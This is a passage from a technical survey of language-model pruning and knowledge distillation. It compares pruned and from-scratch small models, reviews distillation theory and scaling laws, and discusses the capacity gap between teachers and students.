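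A group of components can also be indispensable when no single member is, even without any compensation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using examples where the picture conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads favoured the answer from general knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, removing any one of them did not. Each single removal still reduced the original answer's lead, but not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. A test that records only whether the answer changes would make the heads in Qwen-VL look as if they compensate for one another.

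Removing layers together can also do less harm than the sum of removing each one separately. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Skipping the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the loss by a total of 24.7 thousandths of a nat, but skipping all three together raised it by only 8.1. In four groups of three neighbouring layers, the joint increase was 15–33% of the sum of the separate increases. For layers spaced further apart, it was 96–103%. Neighbouring layers may depend on each other's output, so that removing one gives the next an unfamiliar input, while removing the whole group avoids this mismatch.

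These interactions help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove almost any single encoder head but not most of them at once. Testing pairs of heads would take a lot of compute, since the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs, and it would still miss a backup that has a backup of its own. Retesting the remaining heads one at a time after every deletion, as Hinostroza and colleagues did with layers, takes less compute. After the name movers in GPT-2 small were removed, such a test would show that several of the backups had become important, and the engineer would know to keep them.

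## Training experiments: small models cut from large ones against small models trained from scratch

Removing parts from a trained model shows what that model can lose, but not whether a small model needs to start from a large one. Researchers can test this by training two copies of the same small network on the same text. One copy starts with the weights left after pruning a large model, and the other starts with random weights. In a 2026 comparison of half-size versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the pruned copies were well ahead after 50 billion tokens. When the randomly initialized copies trained on as much text as the large model and the pruned copies combined, they ended within two percentage points of the pruned copies.

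The small model cut from the large one and the randomly initialized one are the same size, so comparing them helps test the common explanation that parts can be removed because they are redundant. If the randomly initialized model matches the cut model's performance after training, a network of that size can perform as well whether or not the large model had redundant parts. If it never does, the inherited weights hold something that training a small network from scratch doesn't find.

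### Lottery tickets and image classifiers

Xu and colleagues, who ran the Llama comparison, trace the question to two papers from 2019. In the first, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could match the whole network if trained alone. To find it, researchers train the whole network, delete the smallest weights and reset the others to the values they had before training. The subnetwork does much worse if it starts from new random values, so its starting weights matter as well as its shape.

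In the second paper, Liu and colleagues pruned image classifiers and compared training the smaller networks from their inherited weights with training the same architectures from random weights. When they removed whole units, the randomly initialized network matched or beat the one that kept its weights. They concluded that pruning was useful for finding a good architecture and that the inherited weights added little. When they removed individual weights instead, the randomly initialized network did worse at larger scale.

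### The Minitron recipe

Developers of language models usually keep the inherited weights. Several of them follow Minitron, a recipe from Nvidia that Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, worked out by cutting the 15-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 down to eight and then four billion. It has five steps:

1. Run 1,024 text samples through the large model. Score each head by the norm of its output, and each MLP neuron and each entry of the residual stream by its activations.
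2. Delete the lowest-scoring heads, neurons and entries, which makes the weight matrices smaller.
3. Since several shapes fit the same parameter budget, retrain each candidate on 1.8 billion tokens and keep the best.
4. Retrain the winner on about 94 billion tokens by distillation, with the large model as teacher and the KL divergence as the only loss.
5. To get a still smaller model, prune the one just made and distil again from the original teacher.

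Step 3 includes a short retraining because the damage right after pruning is a poor guide to the final result. Removing some layers along with heads, neurons and entries at first gave a lower loss than keeping all the layers, but keeping them gave the lower loss after about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining. The ranking of the candidate shapes also kept changing for the first 300 training steps.

The eight-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.7% for Nvidia's previous model of that size, which had trained on 40 times as many tokens. That comparison overstates the recipe's advantage, because the older model used different data and the teacher had trained on eight trillion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the recipe cuts the computation needed to train the whole family of three models by a factor of 1.8, including the computation used to train the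 teacher.

They also ran a more controlled test with four-billion-parameter models. All the runs in the table used the same amount of compute except the one with 400 billion tokens. The distillation runs used fewer tokens because some of their compute went to running the teacher on the text.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
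| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Pruned from 15 billion | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15 billion | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from 8 billion | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

With ordinary training, starting from pruned weights instead of random ones raised the HellaSwag score by 4.6 points but didn't raise the MMLU score, which was near chance for both models. Distillation then added 13 points on MMLU and almost nothing on HellaSwag. The table doesn't include a randomly initialized model trained with distillation, so it can't show whether the teacher would have helped as much without the inherited weights. It also gives little evidence of how well a randomly initialized model could eventually do, since that model was still near chance on MMLU after 400 billion tokens.

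### Half of Llama 3.1 8B

Xu and colleagues gave models trained from scratch a better chance. They first trained a parent model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens of web text, so that they knew exactly how much text it had seen. They then removed half of its parameters with each of six methods and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. For every pruned model, they also trained two models with the same architecture from random weights, one on the same 50 billion tokens and the other on all 250 billion. They chose the learning rate separately for each experiment and did not use distillation.

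Two of the six methods are simplified versions of Minitron. The depth version removes 16 consecutive layers out of 32. The width version keeps all the layers but shortens the residual stream from 4,096 entries to 3,072 and removes about a third of the MLP neurons. FLAP removes heads and neurons whose inputs vary little, and Sheared LLaMA learns during training what to remove. Wanda and SparseGPT delete individual weights, either anywhere or two in each group of four. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

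| Method | Pruned, 50 billion tokens | Random, 50 billion | Random, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron width | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, two of four | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT, two of four | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| Wanda, anywhere | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
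| SparseGPT, anywhere | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

After training on 50 billion tokens each, the pruned copies scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than the randomly initialized copy. With 250 billion tokens, the randomly initialized copy scored 1.2 points higher than the copy pruned with Minitron width, but still 0.9 points lower than the one pruned with Wanda.

Xu and colleagues conclude that inherited weights have lasting value only when pruning is fine-grained, such as when individual weights are deleted. This would agree with what Liu and colleagues found in image classifiers, but the table only partly supports the conclusion. FLAP removes whole heads and neurons, yet the model pruned with it kept the largest lead, 1.4 points. The differences are also small. Xu and colleagues' error margins for individual tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.6 points for the difference between two averages,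 and they trained each model only once.

Random copies with scattered zeros may also do worse because a network with a fixed pattern of zeros is hard to train from random weights, as Xu and colleagues note and the lottery ticket experiments had found. A network of the same size without zeros avoids this problem. The random copy with the same shape as the Minitron width model reached 67.5%, only 0.6 points below the best pruned model in the table.

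Training the parent, pruning it and retraining the result took about 1.6 times the computation of the 250-billion-token run, despite using the same number of tokens, because each token takes about 1.7 times as much computation in the parent as in the Minitron width model. In this case, a developer with no large model yet would have used less computation and got a slightly better result by training the small model directly. The 50-billion-token comparison is the relevant one for developers who can download a large model, and it clearly favors pruning.

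### Longer training and deeper cuts

The pruned copy's lead shrinks as both copies train for longer. The next table shows the lead in percentage points when both train on the same number of tokens.

| Tokens for each copy | Minitron depth | FLAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | +10.9 | +16.4 |
| 30 billion | +7.1 | +11.8 |
| 50 billion | +3.7 | +8.8 |
| 250 billion | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 500 billion | +0.8 | +3.8 |

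For Minitron depth, the inherited weights gave little benefit beyond the training already put into them. A copy that started from random weights and trained on 500 billion tokens scored 67.3%, while a pruned copy scored 67.0% after 450 billion tokens, counting both its parent's training and its own retraining. FLAP is the exception. Its pruned copy was still clearly ahead after 500 billion tokens, though almost half of that remaining lead comes from a single test of yes/no questions.

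The advantage of pruning lasts longer when the parent model is better. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. They removed half its layers and retrained it on 500 billion tokens. It scored 69.2%, compared with 68.1% for the pruned copy of the parent trained on 200 billion tokens.

They also varied how much they removed, training each copy on 50 billion tokens. They write in their summary that pruning loses its advantage when about 81% of the parameters are removed, but this is true only when whole layers are removed.

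| Parameters removed | Lead of Minitron depth | Lead of Minitron width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

At 81.3%, the depth version has only two of its 32 layers left, so it keeps little of the parent's step-by-step computation. The width version still has all 32 layers, and its lead hardly shrank.

The head start doesn't require the removed parts to have been redundant. Right after pruning, the Minitron width model had a perplexity of about 37,000 on Wikipedia text and averaged 33.5% on the eight tests, about the level of guessing. By the standard of any removal experiment, the missing parts were essential. After training on 50 billion tokens, this model was still 6.4 points ahead of the randomly initialized copy. Inherited weights can therefore save a lot of training even when the pruned model doesn't work before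 retraining. Wanda's model, by contrast, scored 64.3% before any retraining, against 68.6% for the intact parent.

### What distillation adds

Xu and colleagues left out distillation, which they acknowledge could improve the pruned models. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) included it in a similar comparison at larger scale. Their teacher was Qwen3-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, fewer than four billion of them active per token. They removed the last 12 of its 48 layers, narrowed the residual stream by a quarter and merged the 512 experts in each layer into 256. This left 23 billion parameters, with two billion active per token. They then trained each student on 120 billion tokens.

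| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.2 | 90.1 | 82.68 |
| Random start, distillation | 65.1 | 73.4 | 61.66 |
| Pruned start, ordinary training | 72.8 | 81.8 | 69.96 |
| Pruned start, distillation | 75.7 | 83.2 | 73.45 |

Starting from pruned weights added 11.8 points when both students had a teacher, while having a teacher added 3.5 points when both students started from pruned weights. The randomly initialized student with a teacher did worse than the pruned student without one, so distillation could not replace the inherited weights at this budget. But Tang and colleagues did not train a randomly initialized student for longer, and 120 billion tokens is within the range where the randomly initialized copies of Llama were still far behind.

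With 400 billion tokens, the pruned student's average rose only to 75.0, almost eight points below the teacher. Tang and colleagues recommend pruning in two stages with training in between, which raised MMLU from 75.9 to 77.4. But their preferred version lowered the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 74.0 to 70.7, and its average over the eight tests was no higher than with a single stage.

The choice of experts also matters less after long retraining, as the choice of layers often does after fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues cut a smaller mixture-of-experts model to a quarter of its size in nine ways, each using a different combination of rules for selecting and merging experts. After 400 billion tokens of retraining, all nine versions scored between 68.7 and 69.7 on MMLU, though they differed more on programming.

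Long retraining can also restore much of the skill at written mathematics that light retraining does not recover. When Tang and colleagues removed the last four of 24 layers from another model, its GSM8K score fell from 82.4 to 2.1, while its MMLU score fell only from 75.6 to 73.9. After distillation on 120 billion tokens, the GSM8K score returned to 77.9.

Developers disagree about whether to mix distillation with ordinary training on the real next token. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend distillation alone. Tang and colleagues report that a mixture is better for knowledge, because it raised MMLU from 74.2 to 74.9. Across their eight tests, though, the mixture scored 72.9 on average and distillation alone scored 73.1, so the choice seems to matter little.

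Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *E³-Pruner*, compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning after removing layers from Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. Both improved the pruned models, but distillation improved them more. They also tracked how consistently the pruned models behaved like the original, using 400 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Consistency rose steadily under distillation but improved little under ordinary fine-tuning, and it declined under fine-tuning when only an eighth of the layers were missing. The paper describes the consistency score only as average accuracy on these questions, so it is unclear how the score separates agreement with the original from getting the right answer. If the result holds, distillation restores the original model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning partly builds a different one with similar scores.

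Their full method, which learns which layers to remove and gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is uncertain, needed only half a billion tokens. It removed a quarter of Qwen3 32B's layers, and the model's score on MATH-500 fell only from 96.8% to 96.0%. The score fell further on harder tests, from 71.3% to 64.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and from 66.9% to 60.3% on LiveCodeBench.

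### Released models made this way

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) extended the recipe to models from other companies. They did not have those models' training data, and found that a teacher model is less effective for distillation on data it was not trained on, so they first fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own data. An eight-billion-parameter model cut from Mistral NeMo 12B and distilled on 380 billion tokens matched its teacher, scoring 69.5% on MMLU against the teacher's 69.0%, and 58.5% on GSM8K against 56.4%.

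They also made two models with 4.5 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, using 94 billion tokens for each. One has half the original's layers, and the other has all of them but is narrower.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 48.6% | 83.8% |
| Half the layers removed | 58.7% | 16.8% | 71.1% |
| All layers kept, narrower | 60.5% | 41.2% | 79.8% |

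*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* used the model with half the layers as an example of lasting damage to mathematical ability. The narrower model is the same size and was trained with the same teacher on the same number of tokens, but it kept 85% of the original model's GSM8K score. The damage therefore came mainly from removing layers, and much less from halving the number of parameters. Further training on mathematics, code and instructions closed most of the gap between the two models.

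Several developers have since released models made by pruning and distillation:

- *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter Nvidia model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Its developers cut it to 47 billion parameters, distilled three candidate shapes on about seven billion tokens each and trained the best one on 63 billion more.
- *Ministral 3* (2026) presents a family of small models from the French company Mistral, all descended from the larger Mistral Small 3.1. The developers pruned it, distilled the result, and pruned again for the next size down, in a single pass through the training data.
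- *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the Minitron recipe to a model for Polish.

All three releases train the pruned model with the KL divergence as the only loss. Their makers chose the method mainly to reduce training, and *Ministral 3* reports that it needs much less computation than training each small model from scratch. The releases show that the method works in practice, but not that the small models needed their large parent models. Testing that would require training a copy of the small model from random weights for a comparable amount.

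### How well a small model can do without a parent

The strongest evidence that a small model can perform well without a large one is that randomly initialized small models scored almost as well as the full-size parent. Xu and colleagues' parent model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 68.6% on the eight tests after training on 200 billion tokens. A randomly initialized model with 4.5 billion parameters averaged 67.5% after 250 billion tokens, without inherited weights or a teacher. On these tests, the extra 50 billion tokens roughly made up for the model's smaller size.

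This surplus differs from the unused and duplicated parts that removal experiments are designed to find. The large model may use all its parameters and still gain little from having so many, so small models can do well even if nothing in the large one is redundant.

The result may not extend to parents with much more training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.0% on the same tests, well above the best random copies in these experiments. Those copies were smaller and had trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used, so the gap may reflect the amount of training, the smaller size or both. Separating the two effects would require training a random copy on trillions of tokens, and pruning is meant to avoid training on that scale.

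The multiple-choice questions and perplexity that Xu and colleagues used can also fail to detect problems in the text a model generates. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, had Llama models continue passages from Wikipedia and counted how often the text got stuck repeating itself. With random sampling, this happened in 5.9% of the original model's texts. After pruning and light fine-tuning, the share was 12.4% for a narrower model and 15.4% for one with fewer layers. When the models always chose the most probable token, the share was 26.6% for the original and about 63% for both pruned models. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens may fix this, but a pruned copy and a randomly initialized copy with equal multiple-choice scores could still differ in how well they write.

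## Theory and scaling laws: why learning from a teacher helps

Redundancy in a large model could explain why a smaller network with nearly the same abilities exists, but not why the small network learns faster from a teacher's probabilities than from the text alone. Only the labels differ between the two cases, so the explanation must lie in how they affect training. Researchers have proposed that the teacher's labels correct mistakes, carry extra information, protect against overfitting or contain less noise. Recent theory and experiments on language models give the most support to the lower-noise explanation, though it doesn't explain everything.

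### The first explanations

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) asked whether networks with one hidden layer do worse than deeper ones because they can't represent the right function or because training doesn't find it. They trained nine deep networks to recognise speech sounds and averaged their logits. They then trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce these averages, without the true labels, on the same 1.1 million snippets of speech.

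| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 12 million | True labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Averaged logits | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | True labels | 21.9% |
| The nine deep networks together | 125 million | True labels | 18.5% |

With the teachers' labels, the single-layer network did slightly better than a three-layer network of the same size. Ba and Caruana concluded that the main limitation was the training procedure, not what the network could represent. The single-layer network was still 3.1 points worse than its teachers, so the experiment doesn't show that a network a tenth of the size could replace the nine teachers. Ba and Caruana attribute the gap to a lack of extra unlabelled speech.

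Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why the teachers' labels helped. A teacher may correct mislabelled examples, or replace a pattern too complex to learn from the available data with a simpler one. Its probabilities also show how uncertain each example is, whereas a true label is one for a single class and zero for the other 182. Ba and Caruana see all of these as protection against overfitting, which began early when they trained single-layer networks on the true labels.

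Hinton and colleagues emphasised the information in the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. To test how much a student can learn from such differences, they removed every 3 from its training set of handwritten digits. The student could then learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that 3s almost never occur. After they corrected for this by adding a constant to the logit for "3", it misclassified only 14.

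A clear 2 always has the hard label "2", so collecting more labels for it would never show the student that it looks a little like a 3. In text, the same words can continue in many ways, and hard labels reveal this over many examples. The main benefit of a soft label for text is that it provides this information in one example. Hinton and colleagues also mentioned this advantage, noting that soft labels make the gradient vary much less from one example to the next.

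### Noise in hard labels

Suppose a token follows a certain context 80% of the time. A model that estimates this probability from 100 hard labels has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so it would often arrive at 0.76 or 0.84. An exact soft label gives 0.8 on the first example, with no error at all. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 1,600 hard labels.

Real teachers make errors. If the true probability is 0.8 and the teacher gives 0.78, a student that copies the teacher will be off by 0.02 however long it trains. An estimate from hard labels has a standard error of 0.02 after 400 examples and keeps improving with more. An imperfect teacher is therefore most useful when data is scarce, and with enough data, copying it is worse than learning from hard labels.

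### The noise-reduction theorem

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a more general result for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Each example has features x and a label y. The teacher uses all the features, while the student uses only a subset v. Both make predictions by applying a fixed function h to a weighted sum of their features. The teacher has the best possible weights θ*, and its prediction h(xᵀθ*) equals the true average label for inputs with features x. The student adjusts its weights after every example, and its estimate is the average of those weights over all t steps.

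Xie and colleagues first prove that the student converges to the same weights γ* whether it trains on the real labels or on the teacher's predictions. The teacher's errors are uncorrelated with all of its features, which include all of the student's, so using its predictions as labels doesn't change which weights are best for the student.

The second result concerns how far the student still is from γ* after many steps. With either kind of label, the remaining error approximately follows a normal distribution with covariance

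H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ / t,

where H is the curvature of the loss at γ* and C is the noise in the gradient. The two kinds of label give different values of C:

C_hard = E[(h(vᵀγ*) − y)² vvᵀ]

C_soft = E[(h(vᵀγ*) − h(xᵀθ*))² vvᵀ]

C_hard − C_soft ≥ E[Var(y | x) vvᵀ] ≥ 0

Here E is the average over examples, and Var(y | x) is the label noise, the variation in the label that remains when all the features are known. The teacher removes this noise from the gradient, so C_soft contains only the contribution from the features that the student can't use.

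For example, suppose the true probability is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.7 for the other half, and the student has no feature that separates them. Its best prediction is 0.8 for both. Hard labels vary around 0.8 with a variance of 0.16, while the teacher's labels are either 0.9 or 0.7 and have a variance of 0.01. The difference of 0.15 is the average label noise, (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)/2. After 100 examples, the standard error is 0.04 with hard labels and 0.01 with the teacher's. The student arrives at the same prediction either way, but needs 16 times as many hard labels for the same precision.

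In the second model, the teacher helps even though there is no label noise. The student has to find the strongest direction in a matrix, and the teacher supplies a simplified matrix that keeps only the r strongest directions. If the strongest direction has strength λ₁ and an unwanted one has strength λ, each training step near the solution multiplies the unwanted part of the student's answer by about 1 − η(λ₁ − λ), where η is the step size. If the teacher has removed the unwanted direction, the factor is 1 − ηλ₁. With λ₁ = 1, λ = 0.65 and η = 0.1, about 17% of the unwanted part remains after 50 steps on the original matrix, compared with 0.5% on the teacher's matrix.

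This resembles Ba and Caruana's suggestion that a teacher can simplify a pattern. But the teacher doesn't speed up the removal of directions it keeps, and the proof that distillation is faster overall assumes a matrix that is large relative to the precision required.

### How well the theorem fits neural networks

Neural networks break several of the theorem's assumptions. Their loss has many minima, so different labels can lead training to different solutions. A real teacher's probabilities are only approximate. The formula for the remaining error also applies only late in training, when the student is close to its best weights. Developers usually stop training a language model well before that.

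Xie and colleagues used GPT-2 models to test the noise account's prediction that a teacher helps most where the next token is most uncertain. They sorted web text into 13 sets by how uncertain a medium-sized model was about the next token. On each set, they trained a small student with and without a teacher, using a learning rate chosen for ordinary training. The student with a teacher reached the same loss in fewer steps on every set, and the saving was largest on the most uncertain text, as predicted. However, each teacher had trained on 6.1 billion tokens from its set and each student on 2.48 billion, so some of the advantage may come from text the student never saw.

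Stanton and colleagues had already found in 2021 that image classifiers don't always behave this way. Under the theorem, a student with all of the teacher's features would converge to the teacher and could not surpass it. Yet some of their students surpassed teachers with the same architecture, and could do so only because they copied them imperfectly. Adding generated images to the training set made one such student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the extra images increased agreement and slightly raised accuracy.

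Imperfect copying can therefore protect against overfitting, which matters most when the teacher is no better than the student could be alone. These classifiers trained on a small set of images many times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so overfitting probably explains less of the benefit for them.

### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a teacher helps across hundreds of language models. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students trained on different text from their teachers, with only the teachers' probabilities as targets.

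The researchers first fitted a formula for ordinary training, in which a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has the loss

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, about 1.22 nats per token, and the other letters are fitted constants. From 697 distillation runs, they then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

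- L_T is the teacher's own loss on real text, which a student that copied it perfectly would share.
- L_T^(−c₀) increases as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
- The factor in square brackets compares the teacher with L̃_S, the loss that the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With its negative exponent, this factor also increases as the teacher improves, and it approaches 1 for very strong teachers.
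- The last factor is the error due to the student's limited size N_S and number of training tokens D_S.

The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, even for models stronger than those used to fit it. It includes the teacher's loss but not its size or amount of training, because Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers with the same loss produced equally good students. The formula adds only positive amounts to L_T, so it can't describe a student that beats its teacher. This happened in some runs where the student was larger than the teacher and hadn't trained long enough to match its predictions.

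Busbridge and colleagues also ran experiments that help to test these explanations. Hinton and colleagues had used high temperatures on handwritten digits, but language models learned best at a temperature of 1, and temperatures above 3 made them worse. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that this is because the student needs to learn the true ambiguity of language.

They also trained students on only the teacher's most probable token. These labels contain no random noise, but they teach the wrong probability. In the earlier example, a student would learn 1.0 instead of 0.8. The students became overconfident, and more training made this worse. Soft labels therefore help by reducing noise while keeping the probabilities approximately right.

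### When a teacher is worth using

The fitted formulas predict that the teacher's advantage shrinks with more data. With 20 billion tokens and a teacher whose loss is 2.0, a student with one billion parameters should reach a loss of 2.28. With ordinary training, the same model should reach 2.37 on 20 billion tokens and would need about 58 billion to match the distilled student's loss. With 512 billion tokens, the predicted losses are 2.15 with the teacher and 2.16 without.

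Given enough data, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation. Busbridge and colleagues found that both methods approach the same final loss if the teacher is ideally chosen, as in the theorem. With any other teacher, the distilled student ends up with a higher loss than with ordinary training, like the student that copies a probability of 0.78 when the true probability is 0.8.

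A fair comparison also has to count the computation that the teacher uses. If F(N) is the cost of running a model with N parameters on one token, the total cost of distillation is approximately

3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T,

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. A teacher three times the student's size roughly doubles the cost per token even if it already exists, so the student can train on only half as much text for the same budget.

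Distillation is more efficient than training the student directly only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a teacher would have to be trained for just one student, training the small model directly gives a lower loss, except at very large budgets, where the two approaches give about the same result.

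### The capacity gap

A better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their experiments, and their formula reproduces it. The table gives the formula's predictions for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. With ordinary training, this student's predicted loss is 2.48.

| Teacher's loss | Student's extra loss | Student's loss |
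|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 0.58 | 2.48 |

The student can copy the weakest teacher almost perfectly, but that teacher is worse than the student would be if trained without one. Once the teacher's loss falls below about 2.2, the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so the student gets worse. The exact turning point is uncertain because the differences in student loss near the optimum are about as large as the formula's prediction error.

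The researchers explain the gap with a simple model in which the right answer is a weighted sum of basic functions. Suppose there are 16 functions, each with a weight of 1, and the student can use only the first four. The sum of each model's squared weights can be at most 4. A teacher that uses the same four functions can give each the correct weight of 1. It misses the other 12, so its squared error is 12, and a student that copies it has the same error.

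A larger teacher that uses all 16 functions has to give each one a smaller weight. The best weight is 0.5 for each, which reduces the teacher's squared error to 16 × 0.5² = 4. But the student can copy only the first four weights, which are now wrong by 0.5 each, so its squared error rises to 12 + 4 × 0.5² = 13.

It is unclear whether large language models make this kind of trade-off, since their limits are much less rigid. However, Busbridge and colleagues found a capacity gap in small neural networks on an artificial task with easy and hard cases. The gap appeared both when they enlarged the teacher and when they kept its size fixed but trained it on more data, so a capacity gap does not require a large difference in size.

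One proposed remedy is to put models of intermediate size between the teacher and the student. In *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such a chain and combined the weights of neighbouring models to create students with 138 to 537 million parameters. The students did much better than randomly initialized models trained on the same number of tokens. But they also inherited weights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gradual teaching helped.

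### Small students and imperfect teachers

Capacity may have a similar effect when students train on text written by a teacher. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected answers to mathematics problems from two large models. For each problem, they selected either the answer that was already most probable under the student or the one that was least probable. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests after one pass through the training data and after up to five.

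| Student's parameters | Likely answers, one pass | Unlikely answers, one pass | Likely answers, five passes | Unlikely answers, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.8% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| 3 billion | 29.7% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| 7 billion | 45.9% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion | 68.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

Likely answers worked better for every student at first. With longer training, the two largest students gained slightly more from unlikely answers, while the smallest remained far behind and often repeated phrases without solving the problem. Dang and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity to learn from answers very different from their own.

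The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak. The two largest students gained only 1.0 and 1.5 points, and each score is the best of up to 20 saved versions of the model, chosen using the test itself. The students also differ in more than size, since the one with seven billion parameters, for example, had specialised training in mathematics. The large deficit of the smallest students is harder to explain as noise.

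A student can also fail because its teacher is wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed small networks in which the correct answer depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. They prove that making this factor stronger increases the student's error on the real task without changing how the student learns or how well it matches the teacher. In a simplified linear version, the student's average squared error on the real task would be its squared error in copying the teacher plus the variance of the missing factor. If these were 0.01 and 0.20, the distillation loss would be close to zero, but the student's squared error on the real task would be 0.21.

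More training on the teacher's labels can't fix this kind of error, because the missing factor never affects those labels. Random errors are less serious because they can partly average out. Hara and Hino cite earlier work in which this made a student more accurate than its teacher. Developers therefore need to test students on real data as well as on agreement with the teacher.

### What redundancy does and doesn't predict

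If much of a teacher is redundant, a smaller network should be able to come close to it. One of Hinton and colleagues' speech experiments fits this prediction. Ten networks together identified 61.1% of speech frames correctly, compared with 58.9% for one network trained normally. A single network of the same size, trained on the ten networks' combined predictions, reached 60.8%. The ten networks had learned the same task from the same data, so they probably duplicated much of each other's work.

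Redundancy does not explain how fast the student learns. In the linear model that Xie and colleagues analysed, every feature can be essential to the teacher, so a student without some of them can never match it, but the teacher still speeds up the student's training by removing label noise. Redundancy also does not explain why this benefit should be greatest on text that is hard to predict.

The capacity gap is harder to reconcile with the idea that a larger teacher's extra parameters do little. In all of Busbridge and colleagues' comparisons, the KL divergence between teacher and student increased with the teacher's ability. If the extra parameters were all redundant, a larger teacher would be no harder to copy than a smaller one. The better teachers had therefore learned at least some things that the student could not copy.

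Redundancy also can't explain gains without compression. The image classifier that surpassed its teacher had exactly the same architecture as the teacher, and some of the language models that surpassed their teachers were larger than those teachers.

Ba and Caruana suggested that the size of network needed to learn a function may differ from the size needed to represent it. Extra parameters could therefore help a teacher learn a function that a smaller network could also represent. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, however, small language models could do as well without a teacher if they had enough text. The teacher mainly reduced how much text they needed.

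## Inside teachers and students: which circuits and abilities carry over

Comparisons of the components inside teachers and students only partly support the idea that distillation drops redundant parts and keeps the circuits the teacher needs. DistilGPT-2, the distilled version of GPT-2, can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" but fails at the same task with number words. What a student keeps also depends on where its initial weights came from, especially for abilities and traits that the teacher's outputs don't visibly show.

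### Two circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

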